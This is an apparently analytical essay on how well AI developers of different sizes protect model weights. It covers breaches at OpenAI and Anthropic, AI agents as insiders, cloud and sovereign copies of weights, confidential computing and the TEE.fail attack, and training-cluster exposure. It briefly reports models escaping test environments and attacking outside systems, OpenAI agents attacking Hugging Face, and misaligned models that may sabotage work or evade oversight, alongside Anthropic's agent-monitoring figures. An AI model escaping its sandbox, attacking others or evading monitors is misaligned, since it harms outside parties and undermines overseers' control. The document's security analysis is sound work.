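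OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The monorepo's complexity may also have deterred intruders in the past, though AI agents can now search through that much material.

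Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company didn't always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a year before the company reached about 770 employees. Its later growth to several thousand can't have caused those problems, although it may have made them harder to fix.

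### Three intrusions

In early 2023 or before, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details of the company's AI designs but did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, staff were discussing design details where every employee could read them. A small team that discussed its methods this openly would lose them to the same kind of breach.

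In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached OpenAI's monorepo in under 72 hours. They started from a public discussion forum that let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. One employee's account was connected to the monorepo through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers proposed one harmless change to the code as proof and stopped there, so we don't know how much further a real thief could have gone. They say they did not study or download any source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, and OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within 14 hours of their report.

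In the third intrusion, which became public in October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems got into Anthropic's Slack in under twelve hours. Its researchers had spent several days failing to break in before their AI agents found a way through third-party business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, along with Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary information. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach its source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

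The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the rules of its testing programme, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A developer who resigned from Anthropic that September had publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary chat programs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a Ukrainian summary of the Washington Post's report.

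As far as anyone has disclosed, none of the three intrusions reached model weights. The two in 2026 give some support to the idea that a small closed team is easier to secure, because they began in a customer forum and in software for sales and administration. A research team without customers wouldn't need a forum or a sales system, though it would still have to pay and hire staff. But a larger firm doesn't have to connect such systems to sensitive ones. *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, a Turkish report from TRT Haber, says security researchers called the Anthropic case a basic failure of hygiene in third-party software. According to Inc. Russia, Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but that the whole industry has trouble with third-party apps connected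 to company systems.

### Agents as insiders

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with limited supervision) working at any one time on its main internal platform, or nearly six for every employee. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the figure, which comes from Anthropic.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) share the SL5 Task Force's view that such models can be insiders. They write about government agencies, whose rules on insiders mostly refer to "a person" and so may not cover a model. They acknowledge that a model that sabotages work or evades oversight in an artificial test won't necessarily do so in ordinary use.

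An agent can work through an employee's account or have its own. If it uses an employee's account, the developer has no extra account to protect, but anyone who takes over that account can also use the agent to search the firm's files. Hacktron reached OpenAI's repository through an employee's Codex connection. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing. An agent with its own account adds another account that an attacker may be able to hijack, even if every employee is honest. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, therefore recommends giving agents separate identities with narrow permissions and login credentials that expire quickly.

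Agents also connect systems that a security team may have wanted to keep apart. Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, described how Codex read relevant Slack channels, fetched experimental code that colleagues had mentioned there and used it to set up his own experiment (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent with access to five systems links all ten pairs of them, even if they have no direct connection.

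The insider formula assumes that each person's risk is independent, but agents that run the same model are close to copies of each other. If 30,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26 percent. In practice, if the model has a dangerous flaw, thousands of agents may share it, and if it doesn't, running thousands more may add little risk. The number of different models and the permissions they hold are probably better guides to the danger than the number of agents.

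Shared flaws also weaken two-party authorisation when both parties are agents. OpenAI reports that more than 92 percent of its technical staff use Codex, which reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. If Codex also wrote the change, the same flaw could affect both the code and the review, so OpenAI still needs a person or a very different model to check the change.

Anthropic monitors its agents far more closely than most employers could monitor people. Software screens every action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about 1 in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These figures don't include how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how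 many dangerous ones got through.

### Whether small teams keep their advantage

Agents could greatly reduce the number of human insiders. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, described by The Decoder, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. If 1 insider in 1,000 becomes compromised each year, cutting the number of insiders from 10,000 to 100 lowers the yearly chance that at least one is compromised from near certainty to about 10 percent. But Anthropic's own headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, even though its agents have taken on more of the work and may have reduced how many people it needed to hire.

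A developer could use agents to shrink the insider pool without reducing its staff. An agent could run experiments on the weights inside a secure environment and give researchers only the results, so the researchers would no longer need direct access. But because the agent would have that access, anyone who could change its permissions or instructions would also belong in the insider pool, much as system administrators did at the NSA.

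A small team that relies on agents still has fewer people for a spy to recruit, but it may no longer have less software. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If 60 engineers elsewhere managed the same increase, they would produce as much code as 480 used to, with only 60 people to understand and check it. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Each stolen account would also be more valuable to an attacker, because it might control as many agents as a department once had staff.

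Monitoring wouldn't necessarily overwhelm a small team. A team running 300 agents and flagging their work at Anthropic's rate would have about 1,000 transcripts a week for automated review and one for a person to read every two weeks. Building a good monitoring system would take more effort than reviewing the transcripts, and a large developer gets more from that effort because its system covers far more agents.

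### Size, speed or neglect

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees said executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to meet release dates, and that the company added no new protections.

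A security fault is due to size if it would persist at a developer that grew slowly and maintained its software. It is due to speed if it fades once growth slows, and to neglect if managers could have fixed it but prioritized other work. The employees' account of the ignored warning points to neglect under pressure to release models. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors. He was blaming speed and neglect, which a small lab could also have.

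OpenAI's recent changes also suggest that its size wasn't the main obstacle. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. It paid Hacktron $6,500 for its findings, but in November it raised the maximum reward for exceptional findings to $172,000 and announced that it would work with Cathedral to test its defences, as Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports. A company of OpenAI's size could have done all this earlier, and a small developer would have had fewer engineers to reassign.

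Other cases are harder to classify. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. This might be because the companies are large, or only because they are all racing to release models. In 2026, Anthropic left an internal data store unsecured, a mistake that Fortune (2026) compared with accidental exposures at Apple, Google, Nintendo and Epic Games. These are all large companies, so the comparison can't show whether small ones make the same mistake less often.

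A useful study would compare large and small developers that had grown at similar rates and spent similar shares of their budgets on security. Independent testers could use an ordinary employee's account at each developer and count the repositories, chat channels and service accounts they could reach in two weeks. They could also count the internal tools that had changed since their last security review. If the large developers did consistently worse, size would be the likely cause.

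Repeating the test at the same developer would help separate the other two causes. If the results improved after hiring slowed, with no change in security spending, speed was probably the cause. If they improved within months of a security drive like OpenAI's, while the staff kept growing, neglect would be the better explanation. The public intrusions can't replace such a study, because Hacktron and Cathedral both chose famous developers, and there seems to be no published account of a similar attempt on a developer with 60 employees.

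## Copies held by cloud, government and foreign partners

A developer that sells its model widely often puts copies of the weights on machines that other organisations run. Those organisations have their own staff, software and buildings, and the developer's access rules apply there only as far as a contract or the hardware enforces them. A small closed team can avoid this exposure by keeping its model to itself, but must then fund training another way.

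An intruder at a partner that only passes on requests may be able to use the model, but an intruder at a partner with its own copy of the weights could take them.

### Five routes to a customer

A sovereign deployment, one of the five routes below, is a model that runs on infrastructure located in or controlled by a country, for that country's own use. The five routes are the usual arrangements, though contracts differ.

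| Route | Who holds the weights | Who controls the encryption keys | Who staffs the site | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, often on rented machines | Usually the developer | The data-centre owner | The countries where the developer and the machines are |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | The cloud company | The countries of both companies and of the machines |
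| A government's classified network | The government or a cleared cloud company | The government or that company | Cleared staff | That government's law, including its secrecy rules |
| A sovereign deployment | A local operator or a foreign cloud company's local branch | Depends on the contract | Mostly local staff | The host country's, and often the developer's too |
| The customer's own machines | The customer | The customer, unless the hardware prevents it | The customer | The customer's country |

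A developer's service may run in data centers owned by several other companies. In 2025 OpenAI arranged to run ChatGPT partly on Google's cloud in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle remained its main suppliers of computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries*. A developer that rents machines still chooses the software and can keep the encryption keys, but the cloud provider's staff can physically reach the machines.

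A developer gives up more control when a cloud company resells its model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells other firms' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock has one account for each developer in every region where it operates, and that the Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. When a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a full copy of its software in these accounts, which the developer can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but the developer also can't read the logs, so it relies on AWS to notice anyone trying to extract the model.

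AWS employees do some of that monitoring. Some developers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access to their models. AWS's *Data retention* says this review happens inside AWS and the developer does not see the content.

Customisation creates more copies, because when a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy for that customer. The customer can supply the encryption key, but Bedrock has to decrypt the model to run it, so it creates a grant that lets it use the key too.

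Sovereign deployments create a conflict over who controls the keys. A government that pays for its own deployment often wants the model to keep working if the developer, or the developer's government, tries to cut it off, so it needs the keys or a local operator that will obey it. A developer worried about theft wants to be able to stop the model by withholding a key. The host government can also search the building or order local staff to cooperate, regardless of the contract's terms on keys. American law may also apply, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American companies control abroad.

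Some small developers depend on the riskiest of the five routes. Poolside, a start-up that makes AI for programmers, offers new deployments that can run models on the customer's own GPUs. In the older arrangement Poolside describes, the models sat encrypted in a Bedrock account. A bank that won't send its code to an outside service may accept a model on its own machines, so a start-up can win business that a larger rival with only an online service would lose. But the start-up then depends on the bank's security to protect the model.

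### Where the models are now

In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its "proprietary and unreleased" models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. That is no longer the arrangement. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, and AWS offered some of them on Bedrock a day later, as The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and keeps access to its technology until 2032, according to Business Today's *OpenAI takes Codex to Amazon cloud, what’s next for Microsoft partnership?*

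Google joined them in October. CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reported that customers would be able to buy OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, from Google, which competes with OpenAI in AI and search. The models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind an isolated gateway, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026), and at first only some business customers could use them. In December OpenAI (2026) said that eligible AWS customers could also use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. The number of outside companies holding OpenAI's most valuable weights has grown from one to at least three within three years.

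Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and trains and runs them on Amazon's and Google's chips. Google DeepMind needs outside hosts less, because its parent company owns a cloud business. But since 2025 Google has sold a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own data centre, even one with no internet connection.

A cloud company can offer a model without holding its weights. Oracle began offering Gemini in 2025 by connecting its service to Google's, so the model could stay on Google's machines. When Microsoft first added Claude to its Copilot assistant that year, Claude ran outside Microsoft's systems. Counting partner announcements therefore overstates how many places a thief could find a copy.

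An isolated classified network, however, can't send requests to the developer's servers, so someone has to install the weights on it. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US military's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified information. They also report that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, has over 1.3 million users. These users only connect to the models, so they could leak outputs, but the risk of losing the weights lies with the much smaller group that runs the servers.

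National laboratories can also hold copies. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Answering users' questions at that site would require a copy of the weights there, though an office in Abu Dhabi can use a model hosted in Virginia without one. The American government briefly planned to require licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

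Public records show more clearly which companies sell a model than where its weights are stored. A developer could publish how many sites hold complete weights, and how many outside organisations can decrypt them, without revealing any locations.

### Twenty sites at 1 percent each

Suppose 20 sites hold a model's weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year. Applying the insider formula to sites instead of people gives a yearly chance of at least one theft of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. This assumes that sites fail independently, which they rarely do.

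A developer might sell its model through three cloud companies, each with copies in ten regions. If the 30 copies failed independently, the yearly risk would be about 26 percent. But a cloud company's regions usually share software, updates and login systems. If all of the risk came from flaws shared by a company's ten regions, the 30 copies would be equivalent to three sites, and the risk would be about 3 percent.

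So if the risk at each site stays the same, shared software makes it less likely that the weights leak from any of them. But it may also raise the risk at every site, because a flaw that gives access to ten sites is worth far more effort to an attacker than one that gives access to a single site. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a single stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts at 22 organisations. Shared flaws are also worse for a developer that keeps different models at different sites, since it could have them all stolen at once.

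Sites also differ in security, and one weak site can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 19 sites each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing the weights and the twentieth has a 10 percent chance, with independent failures. The total risk is about 11.7 percent. Halving the risk at all 19 stronger sites reduces the total only to 10.9 percent, while closing the weak one reduces it to 1.9 percent. An attacker who can tell which site is weakest will target it first, which raises the risk there further. RAND's SL3 benchmark accordingly calls for a developer's suppliers to be as secure as the developer itself.

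A developer's own offices and servers may be less secure than its partners'. If a start-up has a 5 percent yearly chance of losing its weights and gives a copy to a cloud company with a 0.1 percent chance of losing them, the total risk rises only to about 5.1 percent. If the start-up had already cut its own risk to 0.1 percent, the same copy would double the total. Outside copies therefore matter more for developers that are already very secure, and a small team gains little security from having no partners until it has reduced its own risk.

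### Three outsiders who had access

In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the 4chan message board that let anyone download them. The leak was possible because Meta had given complete copies to many people outside its control. A start-up that did the same would have been just as exposed, even with far fewer employees than Meta's tens of thousands.

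The next leak involved a start-up's model. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral, a French developer less than a year old with a few dozen employees, had trained it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee at an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark may help identify who leaked a file, but it can't reverse the leak. RAND cited this leak and the previous one as at least one, and arguably two, cases of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

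In the third case, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, in spring 2026. Anthropic had restricted it to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because of how capable it considered the model at hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that members of a private Discord channel got in on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's online location from naming patterns in data stolen from Mercor, a recruitment firm that works with AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool.

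Anthropic did not fully confirm the account. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, the group had supplied screenshots and live demonstrations, but a spokesperson said the company was investigating reports of possible unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic had found no sign that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and nobody has reported that it took any weights.

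Meta and Mistral each permanently lost control of a model because Meta's outside researchers and Mistral's customer had the file. Anthropic could cut the Discord group off because Anthropic's contractor apparently had only a way to use the model. This suggests that withholding the file protects a developer better than choosing trustworthy people to hold it. All three developers, despite their different sizes, were exposed through people they didn't employ.

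None of these incidents involved weights hosted by a cloud company, and there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model from one. That is mildly reassuring, but a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model this way would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Running a model on a machine whose owner can't read it

Encryption normally protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Anyone with full control of the machine can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and it is the main response to concerns about copies held by outside partners.

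The processor sets aside a protected area that the machine's owner, administrators and operating system can't read. The weights arrive encrypted. Before the developer releases the key, the processor produces a signed statement identifying the exact software in the protected area, a step called attestation. The developer's key server checks that the signature is valid and the software is on an approved list, then sends the key directly into the protected area, where the processor decrypts the weights and runs the model.

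If confidential computing works, a copy in Abu Dhabi or on a bank's own servers could be nearly as safe as one the developer holds itself. RAND made the technology an SL4 measure, and its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it "nascent and not production-ready". The hardware has improved since then. Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend the protection to groups of processors working together, which large models need, and Google uses the technology for the version of Gemini that runs in customers' data centres.

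The main weakness of confidential computing is physical access, because the people who run an outside site can open the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to spy on the connection between a computer's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, and showed that they could undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips too. On AMD's processors they did not get the attestation keys, but they extracted other secret keys from software running inside the protected area. With an Intel attestation key, a dishonest host can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's key server will send that machine the key to the weights. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind.

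Attestation shows only which program is running. A program with a flaw that leaks the weights will still pass the check if it is approved. The developer must therefore review the approved program carefully and protect the people who can add software to the approved list, because they are insiders at every site. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A classified site on an isolated network can't contact a key server at the developer's headquarters. Someone has to put a key server inside the network, and the developer can then no longer shut the model off remotely. A developer might reasonably use confidential computing to protect its weights from a cloud company's ordinary staff, but it shouldn't yet rely on confidential computing alone against a host that wants to steal the model.

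Small developers can use the same chips as large ones, and reviewing one approved program protects every site that runs it. A developer with 20 sites therefore gets more from that review than one with two, although each site adds some costs.

### What a developer gives up by refusing partners

Outside copies are hard to avoid because cloud companies bring in so much revenue. Their share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts it at 48 percent for the first half of 2026. These sales came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, and Anthropic paid the cloud companies roughly $351 million on them, or 16 cents per dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*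 (2026).

A developer that refused to sell through cloud companies wouldn't necessarily lose half its revenue, since some customers would buy from it directly. But Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies' sales networks gave it a reach that any single organisation would find difficult to replicate. The cloud companies already have contracts with most large businesses, and CNA notes that customers can pay for OpenAI's models with money already committed to Google Cloud. A developer that wanted the same customers without the cloud companies would probably have to hire a large sales force, so one that keeps its weights away from partners may not be able to keep its headcount small unless it accepts much lower sales.

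Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and took in about $4.6 billion in revenue, according to figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With the cloud companies' fees deducted from revenue, computing cost about $3.1 billion more than Anthropic took in. Without any sales through those companies, the gap would have been about $4.9 billion, or somewhat less because serving fewer customers takes less computing. Even with those sales, Anthropic needed investors to pay for its computing, and it had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026. Access to capital may matter more than early revenue for a developer trying to reach the frontier, although investors presumably gave Anthropic so much partly because its sales were growing.

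Developers can also sell through partners without giving them copies of every model. They can let a cloud company take the orders and forward the requests to their own servers, as Oracle does for Gemini. The reseller then doesn't need its own copy, but this won't suit customers whose rules require the data to stay inside a particular cloud or country. A developer can also send only older models to outside sites and keep the newest one on its own servers. That would limit the damage from a theft, though OpenAI's sale of Astra through rival clouds suggests that competition pushes developers to send out their newest models too.

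Refusing resale might also remove less exposure than it appears to. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's machines. Leaving Bedrock would eliminate the copies in accounts that AWS controls and give Anthropic control over the software and the keys, but other copies would still be in Amazon's data centres.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, comes closest to being a small closed team. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent AI. By April 2025 it had roughly 20 employees and had raised about $3 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025 alone. It also arranged to use Google's chips through Google's cloud, so even a team with no customers may train its model on another company's machines.

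## Whether frontier computing gives small teams a large attack surface

A developer with 50 employees can have few insiders, one office and no customers, but to train a frontier model it needs roughly as many chips as a developer with 5,000. The data center that houses the chips has its own technicians, contractors and suppliers, and the weights pass through its machines for months. If all those people and machines can expose the weights, a small headcount protects the weights less than it appears to.

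### The path of the weights through a training run

Developers train models on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need. A frontier model is too large to fit on one. The model in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), for example, has 975 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). These take up just under two terabytes at two bytes each, while a modern accelerator has about 80 to 300 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the corrections to each weight and for running averages of past corrections. In a common set-up, the total is 16 bytes per parameter, or nearly 16 terabytes for a model of this size.

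The developer therefore splits the model into pieces, called shards, and puts each on a different accelerator. It also runs many copies of the model in parallel to save time. If each copy needs 2,000 accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 holds 50 copies, with about a gigabyte of weights on each accelerator. Each copy processes different text, then applies the average of all the copies' corrections, so the copies stay identical. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 this way in 2024, with 128 copies on 16,384 accelerators.

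Sharding leaves an attacker who controls one accelerator with almost none of the weights, but parallel copies weaken this protection. Suppose an attacker controls a random 1 percent of the accelerators. If the cluster holds one copy of the model, the attacker has 1 percent of the weights. If it holds 50, each shard exists in 50 places, and the attacker has 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. With 10 percent of the accelerators, the attacker has 99.5 percent. Real attackers rarely control a random subset, because a flaw that gives access to one machine usually gives access to the rest. Some training software also stores only one permanent copy across the whole cluster and assembles each layer when it is needed.

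Checkpoints are probably an easier target than shards. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole model, from which the developer can restart after a failure. Failures are common. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. A developer that trains for 90 days and keeps one checkpoint a day has 90 complete copies by the end, though a thief would want only the later ones. All 90 may sit in one storage system under one set of permissions.

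The weights also move during training. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks on one group of machines while another group updates it, so the first group regularly needs the new weights. If two terabytes cross the internal network every ten minutes, the total is 288 terabytes a day, and one extra two-terabyte copy would be hard to notice. An egress limit therefore has to sit at the edge of the cluster.

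Training across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra in 2023, also sends weights over that edge. At the cap of 10 megabits per second discussed earlier, a two-terabyte transfer would take more than 18 days. The developer would need a separate encrypted link, exempt from the cap, and would have to guard both ends. Even a single site may need such links if its buildings are far apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre.

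A small team with no customers can cut some of this traffic by training at one site, storing its checkpoints there, and keeping copies off its researchers' laptops. Thiergart said in 2025 that developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops. The team still needs the same shards and checkpoints as anyone else training a model of that size.

### Who and what can reach the machines

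| Who or what | How it could expose the weights | What it mostly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | They can remove disks or attach devices during repairs | Machines |
| Maintenance contractors | They enter the halls to service power, cooling and vendors' equipment | Machines and buildings |
| Firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system | A hidden change could read memory or switch off protections | Types of hardware |
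| Network equipment | It carries shards and corrections between machines | Machines and sites |
| Chip and server suppliers | They could ship altered parts or a compromised update | Suppliers |
| Scheduling software, which assigns work to machines | Whoever controls it can start a job that reads the checkpoints | Users and kinds of work |

Only the last row depends much on how many researchers the developer employs. Attackers have already exploited weaknesses of this kind. In 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that hackers had taken over servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across machines, because the owners had left the servers open to the internet. In 2025 another firm, Eclypsium, disclosed a flaw in software for the small management computers inside many servers. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login and control a server remotely.

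Suppliers are even harder for a developer to check. Nvidia lists 11 server makers that are preparing systems for its Vera Rubin chips. One cluster would use only a few of them, but each buys parts and software from other companies. A 50-person team is no better able to inspect a circuit board than OpenAI is. Thiergart argued that the industry doesn't have time to move this supply chain onshore, so other controls have to compensate for untrusted parts.

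Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing power in November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824, which is slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. About 80 percent of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the ranking is uncertain. A site may also run many jobs at once. If an accelerator and its share of the server need two kilowatts, the 100,000 accelerators in the example need 200 megawatts, about a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity.

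Companies say little about who works at these sites, and most available figures are promises to local communities. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin would employ about 500 people full-time, and about 800 once a second data centre opened. Meta promised at least 500 permanent jobs at its Hyperion site in Louisiana and said construction would employ up to 5,000 workers at its peak. Builders may work beside running machines, because sites open in stages. New Carlisle, for example, has little more than half the capacity that Epoch AI expects it to reach in 2028.

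The people who repair servers are a greater concern than the guards, electricians and cooling engineers, most of whom never touch a server. The amount of repair work depends on the number of machines. Meta attributed about 78 percent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 interruptions a day, 37 of them from hardware, whereas one of 2,000 would have about one. Software can route around many faults, but somebody eventually has to replace the part. That person has the same access whether the customer employs 50 people or 5,000.

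### Four small developers and their computing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best test of the idea because it has a small staff and a great deal of money. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that it had more than 50 employees, up from about 20 in spring 2025. Estimates of its total funding range from just over $7 billion to $8 billion, the figure Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* takes from The Economist. Until July 2026 it relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia then invested in SSI, which expects to have ten times as much computing within 12 months. If SSI doubled its staff over the same period, it would still have five times as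 much computing per employee.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati in February 2025, launched with about 30 researchers and engineers. It raised $2 billion that July, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. By November 2026 it was preparing to raise another $5 billion, but a third of its team had left, some for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. Nvidia has agreed to help it deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. If that gigawatt covers only the computing hardware and is all in one place, the start-up will be using a site about as large as New Carlisle is today.

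The best-known figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are older. DeepSeek reportedly had about 160 employees in early 2025, and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, paid for its computing. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators. Mistral had a few hundred employees when it raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. It trained Mistral Large 3, released that December, on 3,000 accelerators, and has been building its own computing capacity near Paris.

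| Developer | Staff | Funding | Computing | Does it train at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Over 50 (August 2026) | $7–8 billion | Google's chips, then Nvidia's | Unclear |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 30 at launch; current number unclear | $2 billion, with more in preparation | At least a gigawatt planned with Nvidia | No |
| DeepSeek | About 160 (early 2025) | Its parent hedge fund | Largely its own; 2,048 accelerators for V3 | Close to it in early 2025 |
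| Mistral | A few hundred (2025) | €1.7 billion in its September 2025 round | Rented, and increasingly its own; 3,000 accelerators for Large 3 | No |

None of the four has publicly shown that a small team can train a model at today's frontier. DeepSeek came closest in January 2025, when its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Thinking Machines Lab wrote that its model Inkling wasn't the strongest available. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing by late August 2026, although one of its investors said a first model was days away. That November, the blogger Zvi named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest leading models in *AI #195*. Both companies have thousands of employees.

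DeepSeek and Mistral show that a small team can have a small cluster, and so fewer machines to guard. But they trained their models with a few thousand accelerators, so their example is weak evidence about a small team that needs 100,000.

DeepSeek, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab are also weak examples of small teams guarding weights, because they publish the weights of many of their models. As RAND noted, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Thinking Machines Lab planned to keep the weights of Inkling 2 Small closed for about a week in November 2026, until outside safety tests were complete. A theft in that week would have mattered mainly if the tests had persuaded the company not to publish. Safe Superintelligence is the only one of the four companies whose plan depends on keeping a frontier model secret for years.

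Few other start-ups could attempt it. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 new research labs that had raised a total of $23 billion. If that includes Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, the other 27 raised an average of less than $500 million. Anthropic spent nearly 15 times that on computing in 2025 alone.

### Renting and owning

A small team that owns its computing needs many more people to run it. If Safe Superintelligence operated a site with Fairwater's 500 staff, its headcount would rise from about 50 to about 550. It could hire a contractor to run the building, but the contractor's employees would still have access to the machines.

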